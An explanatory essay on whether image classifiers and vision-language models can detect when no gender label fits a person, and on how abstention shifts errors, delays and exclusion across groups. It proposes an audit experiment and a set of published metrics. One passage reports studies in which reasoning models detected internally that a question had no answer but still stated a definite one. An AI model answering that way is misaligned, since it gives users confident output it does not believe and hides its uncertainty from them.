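Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, gave a model two ways to avoid answering "male" or "female". They used five image generators to make more than 3 million pictures from prompts that didn't mention gender, such as "a person" doing an everyday activity. Other software cropped out each person in the pictures. The vision-language model InternVL2-8B then answered a multiple-choice question about each person's gender, with the options "female", "male" and "unclear/cannot tell".

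The researchers first checked the model on 229 photographs that annotators had labelled for gender by eye. Its output matched 228 of the labels. This shows the model can reproduce perceived gender, but the check used only pictures that annotators had labelled as men or women.

Girrbach and colleagues then repeated the labelling with "nonbinary" as a fourth option. The model applied this label to 332 of 5,675,715 people, about one in 17,000. They considered this too few for meaningful analysis.

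They also worried that the people marked "cannot tell" in the main run might look non-binary. In that run, the model could not recognise the gender of anyone in 302,829 of the pictures that showed people. In the sample they inspected, shade or clothing hid the person, the figure was very small, or the picture was blurred. Some pictures showed only body parts, infants or nonhuman creatures.

The model therefore seems able to detect when a picture contains too little evidence for either label. This is useful because an ordinary two-label classifier would have had to pick one anyway. But a sharp, well-lit portrait of a non-binary person contains plenty of the cues that the model uses to assign "male" or "female", so nothing in the picture should lead it to output "cannot tell".

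The experiment can't show how often the model missed someone whom neither label fits. The people in the pictures don't exist, so they have no gender identity, and there is no correct count to compare with the 332. The generators may have drawn very few people who looked androgynous, or the model may rarely use that word even when it fits. Girrbach and colleagues think current generators don't produce distinct features that indicate a non-binary gender. If non-binary people don't have such features either, a better model wouldn't identify them.

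### When the picture doesn't contain the answer

Some of the best detectors are trained on examples of unknown inputs. Liu and colleagues trained their network further on a large collection of miscellaneous pictures, raising the energy of these and lowering that of the familiar ones. This cut the share of unfamiliar pictures that got through from 33% to 3.3%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the best possible detector of this kind is equivalent to a program that distinguishes the familiar training pictures from the miscellaneous ones.

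The proof concerns inputs in general, but it implies that there can be a limit to what software can detect from faces. Suppose 20 people in every 1,000 are non-binary, and their faces vary in exactly the same way as everyone else's. The best possible program would then give every face the same score, a 2% chance of belonging to a non-binary person, and its AUROC would be 50%. More pictures or a larger network would not raise the AUROC, because the photographs would contain no information about who is non-binary.

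Real photographs probably contain some information about whether a classifier's categories fit a person, since many people choose clothes and haircuts that express their gender. A detector could learn these signs and do better than chance. It would still miss non-binary people who don't show them and wrongly flag others, such as a woman with cropped hair. It would be detecting unusual presentation, which only sometimes coincides with having no fitting label. The signs also change with fashion and vary between countries.

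Software may have no way to detect that a category doesn't apply to someone. A man who objects to being classified by gender can look exactly like his brother who doesn't mind, because they differ only in their opinion.

A detector that worked would create another problem, because "none of these categories fits" is a claim about the person, whereas "don't know" describes only the program's evidence. The research field's terms for such inputs include "outlier" and "anomaly", and Miyai and colleagues note that anomaly detection is mainly for industrial inspection, where the anomalies are defective products. When an airport scanner reported an "anomaly" for Shadi Petosky, officers tried to scan her as a man.

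Building the detector would probably also require a collection of photographs of people known to be outside the usual categories. The researchers who audited gender classifiers in 2019 destroyed their photographs to protect the people in them. Even if a company built such a collection to avoid misgendering people, a hostile government that obtained it would have most of what it needed to find them.

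### Language models that answer anyway

Language models can reply in their own words instead of choosing from a list, so they can ask a question or point out that a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often 20 models did this on 20 datasets, which included more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't state the dog's weight.

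Larger versions of the same model were hardly any better at declining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from, although the training made them more accurate on answerable questions. Their written reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but they then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem has no solution and still not state this in their output. Instructions that described when to decline helped, without causing many more refusals of answerable questions.

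Models that process images have also chosen an answer when none was correct. Miyai and colleagues describe a test that removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions about an image. Two leading open models of 2023 completely failed to withhold an answer. GPT-4V, a commercial model from the same year, did better but still fell short. Adding "none of the above" to the options helped some models much more than others.

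All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may guess more or less often. None of them measures whether a category fits a person. AbstentionBench comes closest, because it includes questions about stereotyped groups that leave out the facts needed to answer. One such question might describe a man and a woman at a meeting and ask which was bad at maths. A model that answers has relied on a stereotype, but both people fit the categories in the question.

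Still, the tests are relevant when someone asks a model to identify a person's gender identity from a photograph. The photograph doesn't show it, so the question lacks information, like the question about the dog. Kirichenko and colleagues found that missing context was one of the situations models handled least reliably. A model that always replied "the picture doesn't show that" would misgender nobody, but it wouldn't detect whom the labels fail to fit, because it would give the same reply about everyone.

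### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether software can detect that no label fits, researchers would need to test it on real people who have described their own gender and said whether "man" or "woman" fits them. They could recruit, for example, 500 people who say one of the labels fits and 500 who say neither does. Within the second group, they should record who wants another label and who rejects the category, because a detector may do better with one of these subgroups than the other.

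Each person would supply a photograph they had chosen and then be photographed again in a plain shirt, with their hair covered and no makeup, under the same lighting as everyone else. The researchers would run the detector on both pictures, and on blurred copies of some of them to measure how much its score depends on image quality. They would fix the detector and its threshold in advance, test it on people whose pictures were not in its training data, and compare its false alarms by race and age.

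With 500 people in each group, a useless detector's AUROC would usually fall within about four percentage points of 50%. Comparing results across the two kinds of photograph would show what a detector responds to.

| AUROC on chosen photographs | AUROC on standard photographs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | About 50% | The detector finds no useful trace in either picture |
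| Well above 50% | About 50% | It responds to clothes, hair, makeup or pose |
| Well above 50% | Well above 50% | It responds to something in the face itself |

The middle result seems the most likely. It would mean that the detector works only on people who dress or style themselves in ways it has learned to associate with being non-binary. The researchers would have to repeat the test in other countries to see how widely this holds.

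The participants would have to agree to all this, knowing how such a detector could be misused. The researchers could publish the error rates while keeping the photographs and the detector private. Even a high AUROC would not settle whether anyone should use the detector, since the researchers would have learned which labels fit each participant by asking.

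## Who bears the cost when a system declines to answer?

Suppose a system classifies 10,000 people by gender, and neither of its two labels fits 100 of them. A detector first screens everyone to flag the people neither label fits. It flags 50 of those 100, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. Only about 9% of the 545 flags are correct. The detector misses the other 50 people whom neither label fits, so the system still gives them a wrong label.

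If everyone the system flags has to wait ten minutes for a member of staff, people with a fitting label account for 82.5 of the roughly 91 hours of waiting. But people whom no label fits wait 5 minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for everyone else. The operator can truthfully report an improvement, because only 0.5% of the 9,455 people the system still labels have no fitting label, compared with 1% before.

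### Higher accuracy overall, lower accuracy for some

Abstention can treat groups unequally even when everyone has a correct label. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), which they summarise in a post for the Stanford AI Lab. They let a program decline whenever its confidence was low and tested it on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose reliably on all five, but accuracy for the worst-served group often improved little. On CelebA, where the program labelled hair colour in celebrity photographs, that group's accuracy fell. On three other datasets it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and it never rose by more than ten percentage points until the program was answering so few cases that the results became noisy.

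One of those three consisted of chest X-rays, which the program checked for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest drain, so a program can learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid. The researchers had selected the X-rays to strengthen the association between the two. Abstention did not appreciably improve accuracy for patients who had the fluid but no drain yet and were still waiting for treatment.

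Jones and colleagues explain such results using the margin, which is the program's confidence in its answer, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. If the program declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 1, this removes every answer with a margin between −1 and 1. Its accuracy on the remaining answers is the share with positive margins.

The table applies this to three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

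| Average margin in the group | Accuracy if the program always answers | Share answered with a threshold of 1 | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The second group gains less from abstention than the first, so the gap between them widens from 24 to 27 points. The third group loses accuracy because most of its margins are negative, and raising the threshold increases the ratio of confident mistakes to confident correct answers. If 90% of people belonged to the first group and 10% to the third, overall accuracy would rise from 80% to 91% while the third group's accuracy fell from 40% to 32%.

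Jones and colleagues proved that, for a wide range of margin distributions including the bell curve, a group's accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more and falls if it starts lower. For people whom no label fits, every answer is wrong, so their accuracy is 0% at any threshold and abstention can only reduce the number of wrong labels they get. The five collections couldn't measure this, because every case in them has one of the listed labels.

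The most promising remedy in the study was to start with a classifier that is about equally accurate for every group. One way to train such a classifier is to focus on whichever group currently has the worst results. With this starting point, abstention improved accuracy at roughly the same rate for all groups. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proved that abstention improves performance for every group under a condition called sufficiency, which roughly means that a given score implies the same chance of being right in every group. The training method requires a group label for each example, so it can't help a group that the training data don't record.

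### Who gets declined

A group can also lose out because the program declines to answer for its members more often. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured this with three vision-language models that labelled pictures as water birds or land birds. Some pictures had a mismatched background, such as a water bird on land. They applied one confidence threshold to all pictures, set so that each model would answer about 80% of them. When they measured confidence by the gap between the two highest label scores, coverage for the group each model answered least often was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall figure.

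Using only the highest score reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised the models' overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second collection, of objects and animals in varied settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one model, the change was no better than adding random noise to the scores. Noise is a useful comparison because declining at random spreads the burden evenly without avoiding errors. Results on birds may not apply to people, but the reversal between the two collections suggests that a developer can't assume a confidence score that worked fairly in one setting will do so in another.

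A system can decline to answer at similar rates for different groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested three programs that predict how students will do on an educational platform, each set to decline about 20% of cases. The programs declined 19–22% of cases for female students, male students and students whose gender was unspecified. The rates differed more by age, at 15–18% for younger students and 22–29% for older ones. The residual "unspecified" group may combine non-binary students with students who skipped the question. The study also used gender only to divide up the results, not as something to predict, so a missing gender label could not make the programs' answers wrong.

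### Abstaining for other reasons

Lenders and colleagues tested their classifier, which withholds predictions that look discriminatory as well as uncertain ones, on American income data. The program predicted whether people had a high or low income and answered about 80% of cases. Under ordinary abstention, which withholds only uncertain predictions, the share of high earners wrongly labelled as low earners differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. This gap was larger than with no abstention, because ordinary abstention reduced these errors only for white men. The new method narrowed the range across groups to 20 points. Its answers were correct 80% of the time, compared with 83% under ordinary abstention and 78% with no abstention. The gaps narrowed less on a second dataset, about reoffending.

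The method's explanations are meant to help a person decide the cases the program withholds. In one example, the program predicts a low income for a Black woman in management, while many of the ten most similar white men have high incomes. Many of those men have more education and work longer hours, so a reviewer might keep the prediction. For a second woman, the similar men match her in education and hours, so the reviewer might overrule it. Lenders and colleagues did not test whether real reviewers would reason this way. Their data recorded sex as male or female and race as white, Black or other, so the program could check for unfair treatment only among those groups.

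O'Neill and Costello built a classifier that abstains when the data contradict every possible answer. It works on groups of people who are identical in every recorded detail:

1. Count how many people in the group have the characteristic the program is predicting.
2. Use Bayesian statistics to work out which counts would be plausible in another group of the same size from the same population.
3. If "everyone has it" is plausible and "nobody has it" is not, predict that everyone has it. In the opposite case, predict that nobody does.
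4. If both are plausible, choose the answer that best fits the evidence from broader groups.
5. If neither is plausible, abstain.

With three cases among six people, both extremes remain plausible, so the program checks broader groups. With 51 cases among 100 people, neither extreme is plausible, so the program abstains. A confidence threshold tends to do the opposite, declining most often on small groups, where there is little evidence. In Adult, one of the three test datasets, 37% of non-white people but only 9% of white people belonged to groups of 25 or fewer.

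The program abstained on 50.4% of the people in the Adult dataset, where it was predicting income, on 11.3% in a bank marketing dataset and on 9.6% in one about reoffending. On the remaining people, it was more accurate than three other programs, beating the best of them by about 9 points for reoffending, 2 points for bank marketing and less than 1 point for income. But O'Neill and Costello gave their program all the data it was later scored on, while the others had trained on 80%. They have not yet tested it on separate data, and it handles only yes-or-no predictions from details sorted into categories.

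The accuracy figures by race and sex leave out everyone on whom the program abstained. In the Adult dataset, the groups it declined to classify averaged about 360 people, and white people were much more likely to belong to large groups, so the burden may have fallen more on them. The data had two sexes and two races, white and non-white. "The data contradict every answer" means only that some people in a group have the characteristic and others don't. It doesn't identify people whom no label fits.

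*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares abstention with "selective friction", in which the program still shows the decision-maker its uncertain prediction but adds a yellow warning flag. The paper analyses both under UK law, using hypothetical systems that predict loan default and reoffending. If groups with sparse records get more uncertain predictions, abstention sends more of their cases to slower and less consistent manual decisions. This could be indirect discrimination, which UK law allows only if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender that abstains would have to explain why it didn't recalibrate the program, set different thresholds for different groups or use warnings instead.

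Sargeant and colleagues consider friction easier to defend, because everyone goes through the same process and the decision-maker keeps a prediction that may still be informative. They did not measure any effects, and they acknowledge that a warning could make decisions worse. A lender might use the warning as an excuse to refuse someone the program had approved with some uncertainty. They cite research in which most human overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged.

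Their argument works only if either prediction could be correct, as with a loan that the borrower will either repay or not. Neither of their hypothetical cases involves a person whom none of the labels fit. A gender classifier that shows "male" with a yellow flag for a non-binary person gives a label that is certainly wrong to someone who may act on it. Withholding the label is better for the non-binary person, as long as whatever happens next is acceptable.

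### After the system declines

An operator has several ways to deal with the 545 people in the invented example. The table compares four of them.

| What happens next | 495 people flagged by mistake | 50 people flagged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The service goes ahead | No loss | No loss |
| The system asks for their own answer | A few seconds | A few seconds, if it accepts what they write |
| They wait | Lost time | Lost time, perhaps with no better answer at the end |
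| A reviewer picks from the same two labels | Lost time, usually followed by the right label | Lost time, followed by a wrong label |

If a system grants the service to everyone it can't classify, the operator bears the cost. For example, if a ticket machine gives these people a women's discount, the transport company loses some revenue, but the people flagged lose nothing. The 50 people the detector missed may do worse, because the machine will charge full price to those it labels as men. People could also cover their faces to get the discount. This default suits services where granting access by mistake does little harm, but it would be a poor choice for a security check.

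If a system by default refuses everyone it can't classify, its operator can exclude people while appearing cautious. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution deliberately declines to decide on people it would rather not serve. An outsider who saw only a low error rate would not notice the exclusion.

Asking only flagged people reveals to them, and to anyone watching, that the system classed them as unusual. Asking everyone avoids this and also includes the 50 people the detector missed. Asking 10,000 people would take about 14 hours in total, compared with 45 minutes for the 545 who were flagged, but it would take each person only five seconds. Where asking is possible, asking everyone seems clearly the best of the four options, provided people can write their own answer or skip the question.

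A delay is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in an error rate. A ten-minute delay may not matter to someone opening an account, but it can make a traveller miss a flight. Delays will also probably recur for anyone the detector flags because of a lasting facial feature.

A human reviewer can end the delay, but the review may be worse than the operator expects. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that pass difficult cases to people. In the chest X-rays used for training, about 3% of cases showed a collapsed lung. Programs that passed on about a tenth of all cases passed on 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. The reviewer therefore sees a very different mix of cases than the program does.

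Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people each sort 150 pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some people saw equal numbers of each, while others saw mostly one kind. The second group was less accurate on the kind they saw most. The researchers tentatively suggest that people expect a fairly even mix and start to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times, as students do in a multiple-choice exam when the answer keeps being "B".

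Other research, on searching images for rare objects, points to a different mistake. People miss more targets when the targets make up about 10% or less of what they see. In the invented example, 9% of the flags are correct. A reviewer who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row may well dismiss the eleventh flag too, even if it is correct. Either effect could occur when staff review people's faces, though nobody in the galaxy study was judging people, and every galaxy had a correct label.

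A reviewer can help the 50 people flagged correctly only if allowed to record that no label fits and let them continue anyway. Concentrating harder would not help a reviewer who, like Giggle's, has only the software's two categories.

### What deployers would need to publish

An overall error rate doesn't show who is worse off, and neither does the number of people the system declined. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* recommends breaking results down by sensitive attributes and documenting what happens to the cases a program declines. Sargeant and colleagues would have operators log how uncertain each prediction was, whether this triggered an intervention, and whether and why the human decision-maker agreed with the prediction. For a system that classifies people, a useful public record would include, for each group:

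- how many people the system labelled, how many of those labels were wrong, and how many people it declined to label
- which label it would have given the people it declined
- how long those people waited, and how many gave up
- what the reviewer decided, and how often someone successfully appealed
- how many people the operator refused without ever reaching a decision.

Any comparison of how often a system declines to answer for different groups has to include people who say that no label fits them. The system's own records can't identify these people, so an operator could ask a random sample of users to describe themselves in their own words and say whether they would accept any of the labels. The sample should include people who gave up and left, since they may have had the worst experience. If 1% of users fit no label, a sample of 10,000 would include about 100 of them. If the system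 had declined to answer for half of those 100, the true rate for the group would plausibly be between 40% and 60%, which is precise enough to distinguish it from a rate of 5% for everyone else.

The operator could also compare the fallbacks by randomly assigning flagged people either to a reviewer or to a question about their own answer, then measuring how long each took and how many people ended up with a description they accept. Even a table of totals can identify someone in a small group, especially at a single branch or airport, so an independent auditor could hold the individual answers and publish only figures combined across many sites.
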